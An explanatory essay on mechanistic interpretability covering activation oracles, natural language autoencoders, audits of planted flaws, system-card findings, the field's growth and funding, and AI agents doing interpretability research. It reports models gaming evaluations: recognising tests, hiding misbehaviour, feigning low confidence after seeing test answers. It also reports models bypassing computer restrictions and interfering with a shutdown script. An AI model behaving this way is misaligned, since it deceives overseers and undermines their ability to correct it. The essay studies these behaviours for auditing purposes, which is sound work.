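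Oracles often guess wrong, and they give no sign of being unsure. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that many answers are too vague to prove wrong, and that the oracles confidently invent details when pressed. Because they are trained mostly to predict nearby words, they can also seem perceptive by reconstructing the text and paraphrasing it. Reconstructing the text doesn't explain the Taboo result, because the secret word never appears in it.

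*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a problem that would matter more in practice. An oracle trained on the activations of a secret-keeping model can fail to name the secret, although other methods can still decode it. The Taboo oracles avoided this because they were trained on the original model, before it had a secret. A developer checking a new model may have no such version to train on.

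### Natural language autoencoders

An activation oracle can learn only from questions whose answers researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction by training on reconstruction, as sparse autoencoders do. One language model turns an activation h into a short text, and a second turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small on average. If the text mentions a cat but omits that it is about to jump, the rebuilt activation will be less accurate, so the first model learns to include details that help the second rebuild h.

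The versions in the paper recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations. The training goal doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. The researchers discouraged such a code by first training both models on summaries written by another Claude model, and by penalising changes in how the first one writes.

The resulting texts are readable, but they contain false details. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, the autoencoder may name a king the passage never mentions. A wrong name can still help rebuild the activation if it points to the right dynasty, so training may do little to remove it. The researchers therefore look for themes and trust a claim more when it recurs at several neighbouring words.

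Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to agents investigating the model from the 2025 auditing game. These agents identified the root cause of the misbehaviour more effectively than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the training data. This addresses one doubt about the original game, in which the winners could search that data. But the test covered only one planted flaw, which the tool's developers already knew about.

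### Behaviour that nobody planted

Oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders had all helped to expose planted flaws. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these methods also help to explain behaviour that nobody planted. The team had no reason to want a poor result, since Karvonen had led the work on oracles, and Ong and Subhash Kantamneni were among the lead authors on natural language autoencoders.

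In one example, Google's model Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, its answer was that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the code returns 2 to 11. When the investigators renamed the parameters a and b, the model made this mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had caused the error.

The researchers collected thousands of such cases and turned them into a prediction task. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the change would alter the behaviour. In some versions of the test, it could consult one of the three tools up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions for either target model, or the predictions made by models from OpenAI and Google. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings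 for each tool didn't help either.

The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. Among changes that altered the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. In the randomNum example, the equivalent would be a report that the model was processing parameter names and a range of numbers, which anyone could tell from the conversation.

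The same observation explains why the tools do better on planted flaws. If the word "tree" is active in a conversation that never mentions trees, an agent can find the secret just by looking for words that don't belong. In the randomNum example, by contrast, the cause was already in the prompt.

This test covered reading activations, so tracing circuits might still do better. The researchers didn't let the predictor alter the model's internals, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. Some outcomes may also be impossible to predict by any method. Even so, explaining why a model did something odd is a large part of what developers want from these tools, and in this test the tools added nothing to a careful reading of the conversation.

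### What checks before release have found

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a system card. In the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, Anthropic reports using interpretability tools. According to a 2026 paper by Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic applied them to questions it could not check in any other way, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so, or silently considers what its grader wants. Anthropic presented most of the examples with caveats about how far to trust them.

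Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which came between those two releases, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Behavioural tests could show that this happened, but not why. The natural language autoencoder's output suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Anthropic's researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers. They could confirm this fault without relying on the autoencoder.

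The tool may not have been necessary. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined this case and three others that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had published, and found that a Claude Opus model could guess the cause in each from a description of the behaviour alone. This is easier than working on a live problem, because somebody had already chosen which features of the behaviour to describe. Still, the best public examples of interpretability generating hypotheses don't show that it found anything a good guesser would have missed.

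The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, shows more fully how Anthropic combines its methods. Astral Codex Ten describes four uses of these methods reported in the card.

The first concerned *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make it look safer than it is. A probe suggested that Mythos Preview recognised its tests between 8% and 17% of the time. If it misbehaved in 5% of test runs, but never in the 17% it recognised, its rate in the other runs would be 5%/0.83, or about 6%, so awareness at this level would hide very little. This estimate depends on the probe's accuracy, and would be too low if the model mostly recognised the tests that matter most.

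In a further check, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested. The model then became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Behavioural tests can't do this directly, because it requires changing what the model represents without changing the prompt. But Astral Codex Ten points out that nobody knows how much of the awareness the suppression removed, so we still don't know how the model would behave without any.

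Another investigation examined cases in which the model tried to get around restrictions on the computer it was using. Features for security risks and unsafe code, identified with a sparse autoencoder, were active at the time. Suppressing them made the model more aggressive. The features were apparently part of what restrained it, much as a person who recognizes a risk may decide against taking it. Although the labels were accurate, someone who used them to choose which features to suppress would have made the problem worse.

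In a third case, the model came across the answers to a test by accident. According to text produced by an activation verbalizer, a tool much like an activation oracle, the model would give the right answer with low confidence because high confidence would "look suspicious". The model did answer this way. Someone who saw only the reply would probably have taken the low confidence for honest uncertainty. This is the clearest sign among these examples of something hidden from a behavioural test, although verbalizers also make things up, and the reply has other possible explanations.

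In the last use, Anthropic studied emotion-like representations and found that positive ones tended to make some harmful actions more likely, including deleting important data. A developer that tried to make a model safer by keeping it cheerful might therefore make it less safe.

Natural language autoencoders offer a second way to measure evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no direct way to check what a model believes, so they tested whether the measurements changed as expected. Mentions of being tested were more common in the autoencoders' explanations on test material than in real use, and became less common when the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. According to the personal blog monkfrom.earth, which summarises Anthropic's account, the figure was 26% on a set of programming problems and under 1% in real use. These checks support the direction of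 the difference, but they can't show whether the true figure for the programming problems is 26% or 50%.

### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers published in July 2026, could also serve such checks. To find the direction that pushes a model towards the word "France", the lens computes

v = average of ∂s/∂h

where h is the layer's activations, s is the score the model gives to "France" as a word to say, and the average runs over about a thousand prompts. A small change δ in the activations then changes the score by roughly v·δ. Averaging removes associations that hold only in one context, such as the word "enemy" leading to "France" in a British account of the Napoleonic Wars.

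*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses the name *J-space* for the part of the activations that these directions pick out. When someone asks the model for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, "France" becomes active in the J-space, although it appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "China", the model answered as though the country were China. Some of the model's reasoning therefore depends on the J-space, rather than merely being reflected in it.

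This could help an auditor. If a model had to work out a deception in several steps, those steps might appear as words in the J-space even if the model never output them. The method also doesn't rely on a second language model, which could make up an answer. But Anthropic reports that the J-space plays no part in most of what a model does, including fluent speech and recalling simple facts. With the J-space blocked, Claude still conversed normally and lost only its more complex abilities. A harmful habit that needs no intermediate reasoning, such as flattering the user, could easily leave no trace there. The paper came out after the Mythos 5 card, and its evidence comes from experiments on how models reason, so it doesn't show how many faults the method would catch in a check before release.

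### How much a clean result would mean

Planted flaws probably make the tools look better than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of it, whereas natural faults may develop more diffusely. Auditors of planted flaws can also compare the flawed model with the original. One version of the tools in *How to train your model organism* (2026) reads only the difference between the two models' activations, which removes much of what they have in common. Auditors can't do this with a new commercial model, because nobody has a version of it that is identical except for its unknown faults.

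*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), by Szablewski and colleagues, finds that how easily interpretability tools can expose a planted flaw depends strongly on the training method used to plant it, as the table above also suggests. A success rate from one set of models may therefore be a poor guide to results on another set, and an even poorer guide to results on flaws that arose by accident.

Nobody knows how many natural faults the tools miss. A check that finds five faults has missed five more if it catches half of all faults, but 95 if it catches one in twenty. The developer sees the same five in both cases, and fixing them doesn't show how many remain.

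All the release checks described here come from Anthropic, which trained the models, built most of the tools and chose which examples to publish. The company has published some unflattering results, including the suppression that made Mythos Preview more aggressive. It has also released natural language autoencoders for open models, so others can test the method, though not the claims about Claude.

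On this evidence, current practice is at level 1 in general and reaches level 2 in a few special cases. The Russian replies are a good example of level 1, because researchers got a hypothesis from the tool and then confirmed it in the training data. The evidence for level 2 is patchy. Oracles matched or beat prompting for some planted secrets, but prompting did better overall in *AuditBench*, and the tools gave no advantage in explaining natural behaviour. The strongest evidence for level 2 comes from work on evaluation awareness, because suppressing it gave Anthropic information that it could hardly have got from prompts.

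Level 3 is much further away. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a serious hidden flaw. If an audit catches such flaws 58% of the time, as the best tool in *AuditBench* did, and never raises false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to about 9.5%. With a 22% catch rate, the average for the models that were hardest to audit, a clean result lowers it only to about 16%. To get below 1%, the audit would have to catch about 96% of such flaws.

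Those success rates come from a lenient test, in which the agent had ten guesses and every model had a planted flaw. Even so, the best tool, which worked by prompting, reached only 86.6% on the easiest group of models. Anthropic's goal for 2027 is reliable detection. To show it had met that goal, the company would need a much higher success rate and evidence that the rate holds for flaws nobody planted.

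## Researchers, papers and money

Raising those success rates will take a lot of research, and for most of the field's history very few people were available to do it. Robert Wiblin wrote in his introduction to a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers five years earlier to hundreds. More researchers should speed up progress, but how much depends on what they work on and how well they check one another's results.

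### A small founding group

Amodei describes Chris Olah as one of the first people to try to understand every part of a network systematically. Olah pursued this work at Google and then at OpenAI, before leaving with Amodei and others to start Anthropic. The founders made interpretability central to the new company and shifted the research from images to language. In 2021 the team worked out the basic mathematics and built the software needed for this shift.

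People who had worked with Olah took the approach elsewhere. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, started OpenAI's automated interpretability project and later joined Goodfire, according to IBTimes UK. Nanda worked on language-model circuits at Anthropic, then independently, and now leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, according to MATS's *AI Interpretability*. By 2026, former or current colleagues of Olah had prominent roles at three competing organisations.

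Many of the field's methods came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Olah's group at OpenAI began the work on circuits, and Cammarata's project there used a language model to label neurons. Anthropic produced the toy models of superposition, circuit tracing and the Jacobian lens. Sparse autoencoders have more varied origins. Amodei says other researchers arrived at them in parallel, and Barez and colleagues trace the underlying idea to research on sparse coding in the 1990s.

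This group contributed little to the development of probes. Researchers who studied language processing made probes popular, and between 2016 and 2019 they catalogued many kinds of information they could extract from activations. The search for circuits also had a precursor in the 1990s, when researchers extracted simple step-by-step machines from small networks. Barez and colleagues describe how separate communities gradually came together under the name mechanistic interpretability. Some of the growth since 2020 is therefore only relabelling. Someone who was already studying activations in 2018 and adopted the new name in 2023 would look like a newcomer despite doing the same job.

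### How many people

In the interview, Nanda put the field at "a couple of hundred people". If that means 200 and a handful means five, the field doubled about every 11 months. If it started with ten people, it doubled about every 14 months. These rates are rough because neither Nanda nor Wiblin defined who counts as part of the field.

A September 2025 tally of AI safety organisations lists 122 full-time equivalents at the ten groups it classes as interpretability organisations. Two people who each spend half their time on the work count as one. Anthropic had 40 and Goodfire had 29, together more than half of the total.

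The tally probably misses many people. Its compiler put each organisation in a single category, which leaves out the interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic's 40, however, may include people who do other safety work. The tally also leaves out university researchers outside recognised safety groups. The compiler estimated staff numbers from websites, and a researcher at a centre listed with 10 people thought the right number was about 18. Given these omissions, 122 is consistent with Nanda's couple of hundred.

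The tally shows technical AI safety research as a whole growing by about 21% a year since 2010, doubling roughly every three and a half years. Interpretability grew much faster, but from almost nothing. Even 200 people is a small workforce. By the earlier rough estimate of two million hours, they would need five years of full-time work to catalogue one model's circuits.

### Counting papers

Counts of the literature vary widely depending on what they include. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a collection of about 13,000 papers and blog posts, organised by what researchers studied and how they analysed it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search of Scopus, a large database of research publications, found only 23 from 2024 that matched "mechanistic interpretability". The collection is larger partly because it covers many years and includes work that describes similar mechanisms in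 different terms.

Narrow counts are more useful for measuring growth because the definition stays the same from year to year. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) used software to assign topics to papers accepted at five leading AI conferences, based on each paper's title and keywords.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
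| Scopus matches for the phrase | 3 | 9 | 23 | – |
| Papers on the topic at five conferences | – | 13 | 27 | 100 |
| All papers at those conferences | 8,733 | 12,121 | 14,399 | 19,800 |
| Topic's share of conference papers | – | 0.11% | 0.19% | 0.51% |

The number of papers on the topic rose nearly eightfold in two years, partly because the conferences themselves grew. The topic's share of papers rose a little under fivefold. The starting number was also small. If the software had found 17 papers in 2023 instead of 13, the rise in the number of papers would have been less than sixfold.

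Several other subjects grew just as quickly. Between 2024 and 2025, papers on mechanistic interpretability increased 3.7 times, compared with 4.3 times for AI agents and 4.6 times for reasoning. Much of the increase may therefore reflect the general growth of language-model research. Still, mechanistic interpretability grew faster than language-model research overall. The same conferences had about 73 papers with a language-model keyword for every one on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, and about 37 in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban think the topic could reach 300–500 papers a year by 2027, but only 19 of the 71 topics identified by their warning signs in 2022 went on to triple.

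Conference counts also leave out some of the most influential work. Anthropic published its research on toy models and circuit tracing in its own online journal, so neither is in the table, although a modest extension of either would be if one of the five conferences accepted it.

### Meetings, mentors and shared tools

The field held its first academic workshop at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The organisers offered $1,750 in prizes and welcomed software, negative results and papers as short as four pages. That year, NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* also invited researchers from the region's universities and companies to a one-day event. The next international workshop, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, attracted over 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for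 a third at ICML 2026. Some of those people may not have worked in the field, since people at large conferences often attend workshops on subjects outside their own research.

In April 2025, between the first two workshops, Amodei wrote that he was concerned by reports that ICML had turned down a popular mechanistic interpretability workshop on "seemingly pretextual grounds", which he took as a sign of cultural resistance in academia. The rejection alone is weak evidence of that, because ICML rejects most workshop proposals. It accepted 44 of 247 for its 2026 conference (ICML, 2026). The 2025 conference had about 150 proposals, so even if it had accepted 44, it would have rejected roughly 70% of them.

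Potts provides better evidence of resistance. He says interpretability researchers are used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. Some of his colleagues think understanding models is overrated and engineers should simply keep improving them. Others think interpretability has contributed nothing to recent progress. Potts responds by citing induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Their discovery helped researchers design better versions of a rival kind of model. He advises interpretability researchers to seek more such successes and rely less on AI safety to justify their work, partly because he wants to recruit more of his colleagues.

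Newcomers can learn the methods quickly. MATS pairs them with experienced researchers, including Nanda, and its summer 2024 programme had a 10-week research phase in Berkeley. MATS reports that one participant in that programme co-founded Decode Research. Decode Research runs Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up a model's features and trace its circuits. Barez and colleagues have also released code notebooks that reproduce key findings, so a student can repeat an experiment before trying a new one.

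Another shared resource is the National Deep Inference Fabric, led by David Bau's group at Northeastern University. It runs large open models on central computers and lets researchers inspect or change the models' activations remotely. This helps university groups that have the skill to study a large model but lack the hardware to run it.

Such tools save every group from building its own, but very few people maintain them. Decode Research had a staff of two in the September 2025 tally. If both had left, much of the field could have lost a tool it used every day.

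### Who pays

AI companies probably spend the most on interpretability, though they generally don't publish the amount. As a rough estimate, if 200 people cost $500,000 a year each, including their computing, the total is $100 million a year.

Investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK. That is about $43 million for each of the 29 people listed five months earlier. A valuation is what investors think a company is worth, not what it has to spend, so it mostly shows that they expect customers to pay for interpretability.

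Amodei wrote that Anthropic would invest in interpretability start-ups and try to sell interpretability itself, especially to industries that need to explain their decisions, as the law requires for mortgage assessments. He wanted it to give Anthropic a "unique advantage" and told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more themselves. Such competition could bring in a lot of money, but it could also make companies less willing to publish, and the field has relied heavily on methods that companies gave away.

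Public and charitable funding is smaller but tends to support things that everyone can use. The US National Science Foundation gave the National Deep Inference Fabric $9 million. In a much smaller request on Manifund, *the first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision*, researchers asked donors to fund a single workshop.

A policy memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, proposes a larger role for the US government. The main recommendation involves a chain of decisions:

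1. A White House science council names interpretability as a strategic priority in the national plan for AI research.
2. The budget office tells agencies to follow the plan.
3. Agencies such as the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ask Congress for money.
4. Congress approves it, and the agencies award grants and prizes.

Researchers would see nothing until the last step, so even a quick success might take a year or more to affect their work. The memo also proposes agreements under which interpretability researchers would help agencies find and fix weaknesses in AI systems used for national security. Its third proposal is that agencies should prefer to buy systems that are easier to interpret. Officials would need a way to rank systems by interpretability, which the memo acknowledges is currently difficult.

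Amodei opposes requiring companies to examine their models with interpretability tools, because the practice is too undeveloped for a law to specify what they should do. He would require them only to disclose how they test models before release. He also favours limits on selling advanced chips to China. He argues that if those limits kept democracies a year or two ahead, democracies could use some of that time to get interpretability ready before building much more powerful AI.

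Nanda, however, told Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular compared with other AI safety research, although it still needed people. He and Amodei could both be right. A company that moved engineers from products to interpretability would increase the total amount of safety research, while a student who chose interpretability over another safety subject would only change how the effort was divided.

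### What a small field gains and loses

When most researchers know one another's work, they can respond to it quickly. They use the same example neurons and test their ideas on the same few open models, so one group's results are useful to the others. Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic followed Goodfire's November 2026 paper on neurons with related findings only two weeks later. In August 2025 the two companies had also organised a meeting together, "Interpretability: the next 5 years", for researchers from universities and industry, and Potts wrote his essay for it. Companies in a more established industry might be less willing to help their rivals plan.

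But a mistake by a few respected people can spread just as quickly. The car-and-dog circuit in *Zoom In* became part of the case for superposition. Anyone could have checked the claim, since the network was publicly available, but it was Cammarata, one of the paper's authors, who withdrew it six years later.

A small field can also put too much of its effort into one method. In a talk summary, Nanda (2024, *Sparse Autoencoders*) called sparse autoencoders a big focus of recent research. By the following summer, in his summary of a conversation with Nanda, Wiblin described them as the field's biggest bet and said they hadn't lived up to expectations.

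Whether such a bet is sensible depends on how much researchers gain by working together. Suppose ten teams each try a different method, and each has an independent 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If all ten work on one method instead, and sharing tools and data doubles its chance of success, that chance is still only 40%. But a team working alone might be too small to make much progress. If each team's chance were 5% instead of 20%, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeded would also be about 40%. Concentrating on one method therefore made more sense when the field had a dozen people than it does now, when hundreds of researchers are enough to test several methods properly.

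One alternative came from outside Olah's circle. Atticus Geiger explains it in a talk, *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, using a network that adds three numbers. A researcher might suppose that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. If so, given 1, 2 and 3, it should hold 3, the sum of the first two, somewhere inside and answer 6. Given 4, 5 and 6, it should hold 9 in the same place. The researcher copies that internal state from the second run into the first. If the explanation is right, the network should now compute 9 + 3 and answer 12. Researchers make many such swaps to test whether the network follows the proposed steps.

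Geiger objects that sparse autoencoders learn only from activations that occur naturally, which he compares to doing science without experiments. He adds that if researchers can already describe a concept, they can use examples of it to train a better detector than an autoencoder would supply. Kantamneni and colleagues later found much the same with probes. Geiger wants researchers to say in advance what would count as success, and praises Redwood Research, a safety organisation, for testing its own interpretability work this way and concluding that the approach wasn't viable. If more groups did this, the field might look less successful for a while, but it would waste less time on methods that don't work.

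Concentration affects what researchers study as well as how they study it. According to the Manifund appeal, most interpretability research was moving to language models, leaving a gap in the study of vision. Yet some of Cammarata's best evidence in 2026 came from retraining InceptionV1, a vision model, at many sizes. Doing the same with a modern language model would cost far more.

By late 2026 the field was less uniform. Barez and colleagues divide it into six research orientations, including the pragmatic and ambitious approaches, the study of how mechanisms form during training, and the study of whether models can explain themselves. Some of the variety comes from disagreement about what interpretability is for, so the six groups may find it harder to judge one another's progress than researchers who all worked on autoencoders did.

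### Research without access to the largest models

Amodei encourages academics to join the field because much of it is basic science that doesn't need enormous computing power, and many already have. Barez and colleagues' survey has 27 authors, mostly at universities, and only one lists a job at a major developer of commercial language models. Sharkey and colleagues' 2025 list of open problems is more evenly mixed, with authors at Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and several small research organisations.

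Bau's group at Northeastern produced one of the early influential results on language models by altering a model's stored knowledge so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When someone asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, so the change had affected more than a single memorised sentence. During this work the group helped develop activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out which parts matter. Geiger's swaps work in a similar way.

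Later research showed that the group hadn't replaced the old fact. Nanda compares the edit to adding ten new database entries that place the tower in Rome while leaving the entry for Paris intact. After a mention of the Eiffel Tower, the edited model could even give Rome as Barack Obama's birthplace. This matters for safety because a developer might think it had deleted dangerous knowledge that it had only overridden. Academics could do both the original experiment and the follow-up research because neither needed a company's private model.

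Some useful work doesn't require access to a model's internals. Nanda's team investigated reports of models interfering with a script meant to shut them down. A colleague read the reasoning that one model wrote out before acting, and found that the model was trying to finish its assigned maths problems. When the researchers told the model that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing, it stopped interfering. Nanda points out that anyone could have done this with an open model. He admits that it's an awkward example for mechanistic interpretability, because his team had more advanced tools and didn't need them.

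Academics have also supplied much of the criticism, such as the tests of sparse autoencoders on open models. But they can't independently check what companies report about their own unreleased models. An outsider who tested the same method on an open model and got a different result might not know whether the method had failed or the models differed. Adding university researchers would therefore speed up work on general methods much more than it would speed up checks of the most capable systems, unless companies also gave them access.

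### Papers and understanding

A larger literature can be harder to learn from. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) argues that when papers appear faster than researchers can collectively make sense of them, the literature splits into groups that seldom cite one another. This makes relevant work harder to find and reproduce, partly because the vocabulary keeps changing. Interpretability already has this problem. *Mechanist* notes that researchers often describe closely related mechanisms in different terms, and Barez and colleagues find that even "feature" and "concept" have no consistent meaning. Two teams could publish explanations of the same circuit without realising it, and a count of papers would include both.

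Barez and colleagues also say that researchers often accept an interpretation because it seems plausible, without testing it rigorously. They consider better evaluation and safety benchmarks the field's most pressing needs. Many papers assume that understanding a model will make it safer, which the survey calls "largely untested". To test that assumption, somebody would have to compare the safety of similar models developed with and without these methods, rather than just hire more people to produce interpretations.

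Papers that correct earlier work also raise the publication count. The Eiffel Tower paper and the work that exposed its limits both count, as do the papers that introduced sparse autoencoders and the ones that found them disappointing. In 2025, DeepMind's team moved away from sparse autoencoders, the method the field had invested in most heavily, yet the five conferences accepted nearly four times as many papers on mechanistic interpretability as in 2024.

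## Experiments on automating interpretability research

Laboratories can also expand interpretability research by giving the work to AI agents, which are language models that write code and run experiments on their own. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) calls the subject "a dream problem for research agents". The experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers can test many of the findings by altering the model. General-purpose agents such as Claude Code already search for circuits when asked. Tan thought the hard part by 2025 was reviewing the agents' work and deciding whether to trust it.

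Interpretability research involves at least four jobs: labelling a model's parts, finding the circuit behind a behaviour, explaining what each part of the circuit does, and choosing what to study. AI systems label parts fairly well. Algorithms can find circuits without using a language model. AI agents have had mixed success explaining circuits, and there is little evidence that they can pick a worthwhile question and pursue it to a good answer.

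### Labelling parts

In OpenAI's 2023 experiment, GPT-4 wrote each label in one attempt. Such labels can easily be too broad or describe the wrong thing, because the labelling model never tests them on passages of its own. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that runs such tests. It starts with a one-shot label for a feature, then writes 12 passages that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It runs them through the model being studied, scores the label on seven measures, and revises it based on the failures.

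One feature had a one-shot label about expressing knowledge and understanding of technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature responded mainly to informal French.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label beat the one-shot label for about 64% of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These win rates are less persuasive than the French example because the agent had up to four revisions and won if any of them ranked first. If the one-shot label and four revisions were equally good and ranked at random, a revision would come first 80% of the time. Revisions of the same label tend to be similar, so the true chance level is probably between 50% and 80%.

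For another feature, the labels "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" had similar average ranks, 2.3 and 2.6. The agent flagged the feature as polysemantic and reported the competing labels. The feature may be polysemantic, but two labels can also tie because neither is right or because the tests can't distinguish them. A feature for dense technical writing of any kind might produce a similar result.

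Researchers often start with a topic and don't know which of a model's many thousands of features to inspect. The same system searches for candidates in four steps:

1. It runs prompts from several categories, such as different languages, through the model and records how active each feature is.
2. It groups prompts that produce similar patterns of activity.
3. For each feature, it tests whether activity is reliably higher in one group than in the others, and drops features for which the difference is small.
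4. A language model screens the candidates that are left.

The third step has to correct for the number of features tested. If 10,000 features had nothing to do with the topic, about 500 would still pass an ordinary test at the 5% level by chance. Even after this correction, the language model kept only 0.2% to 4% of the candidates. The features it kept were more active on prompts from their own category than on random text. This held for five language families and for code, mathematics and harmful content.

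*SAEScientist-Bench* (Yuqiao Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with experts at this kind of search. Ten agents searched 131,072 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B for the best match to each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese or tax filing. The best agent, running on the model Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, while the expert reference features scored 85.6.

Agents came close to the experts at finding features that distinguish texts about a concept from other texts, with a best score of 92.9 against the experts' 98.9. They did much worse at finding features that make the model write about the concept when turned up, where the best agent scored 31.5 and the expert features scored 57.8. A feature can be a good sign that the model is reading Portuguese but have little effect on whether it writes Portuguese.

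Some agents designed a good experiment and then misread the results. One running on Claude Opus 5 compared Portuguese text with Spanish and English translations, then submitted a feature that was more active on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81). But when looking for a cat feature, the same model found that a promising candidate also fired for "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", worked out that it was detecting the letters "cat", and rejected it.

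### Finding circuits

Someone who wants to find a circuit starts from a behaviour and asks which parts of the model produce it. ACDC, an algorithm from 2023, does this by cutting connections one at a time and seeing what breaks:

1. A researcher writes prompts that show the behaviour and pairs each with a version that has a different answer. For example, a model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the paired prompt Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John".
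2. The program treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and blocks of neurons, and each edge carries one node's output to a later node.
3. It works backwards from the model's output. At each edge, it replaces what the edge carries with what the same edge carried on the paired prompt.
4. If the replacement hardly changes the model's predictions, the program leaves it in place, which amounts to deleting the edge. Otherwise it restores the edge.
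5. The edges that remain at the end are the circuit.

Let p be the original model's probabilities for the next word, q the probabilities after the deletions so far, and q′ the probabilities after one more. The program deletes the edge if

D(p‖q′) − D(p‖q) < τ

where D measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. With τ at 0.01, the program would delete an edge that raised D from 0.020 to 0.024 and keep one that raised it to 0.310. Small losses can add up, since 50 deletions that each cost 0.009 would raise D by 0.45. Researchers therefore need to test the finished circuit as a whole.

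The result can also depend on the order of the tests. In the invented network with units for French, German, food and travel, a program that tests the two language units first deletes both and returns a circuit that recognises topics. If it starts with food and travel, it returns a circuit that recognises languages. The algorithm speeds up the search but doesn't solve the problem of rival circuits.

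Testing each edge separately is slow. At a tenth of a second per test, a model with 30,000 edges would take 50 minutes, and larger models have many more edges and take longer to run. A later method called edge attribution patching estimates every effect at once. If an edge carries c on the original prompt and c′ on the paired one, and m is the measure of the model's output, the estimated effect is

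(c′ − c) · ∂m/∂c

The program can calculate these slopes for all edges in one backward pass through the model. The estimate is accurate only if the output changes roughly in proportion to what the edge carries. If m barely changes when c changes a little but jumps when c changes more, the method can miss an edge that matters.

Either method returns a list of parts, such as the ninth attention head in a certain layer, without explaining what they do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) say in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* that finding circuits has become more efficient, but explaining them is still largely manual.

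### An agent and six published circuits

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, March 2026) describes an agent that tries to write those explanations. The researchers tested it on six circuits that others had already found and explained, including two for the Mary-and-John sentences. The circuits had between eight and 64 parts. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of parts and 20 example prompts.

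The agent studied one part of the model at a time. In each round it proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments to test them, and used the results to plan the next round. It could look at which words an attention head draws on, swap in a part's output from another prompt, or translate the activations partway through the model into the words they favour. On average it took 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool requests per part. Claude then grouped parts that seemed to do the same job. A different model, GPT-5, judged which published explanation each of the agent's explanations matched.

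By this measure the agent was competitive with the experts, though it seldom agreed with them completely. But a much simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and explained each part in a single attempt, did about as well. Letting the agent design its own experiments therefore did not clearly improve the scores. Haklay and colleagues also found several reasons not to trust the scores.

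The published answers are sometimes incomplete. According to an earlier paper, one attention head in the small language model Pythia-160M attends to the previous word, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous word got the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that described this head accurately could lose marks for not matching the published answer.

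Language models may also have memorised the answers. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the attention heads involved and their roles. Readers of its earlier analysis would have had little reason to suspect that it had seen the original paper, because it hadn't mentioned recognising the circuit, mostly used different terms and made some mistakes. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering this circuit. For a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, Claude could guess much of the published mechanism from the task alone.

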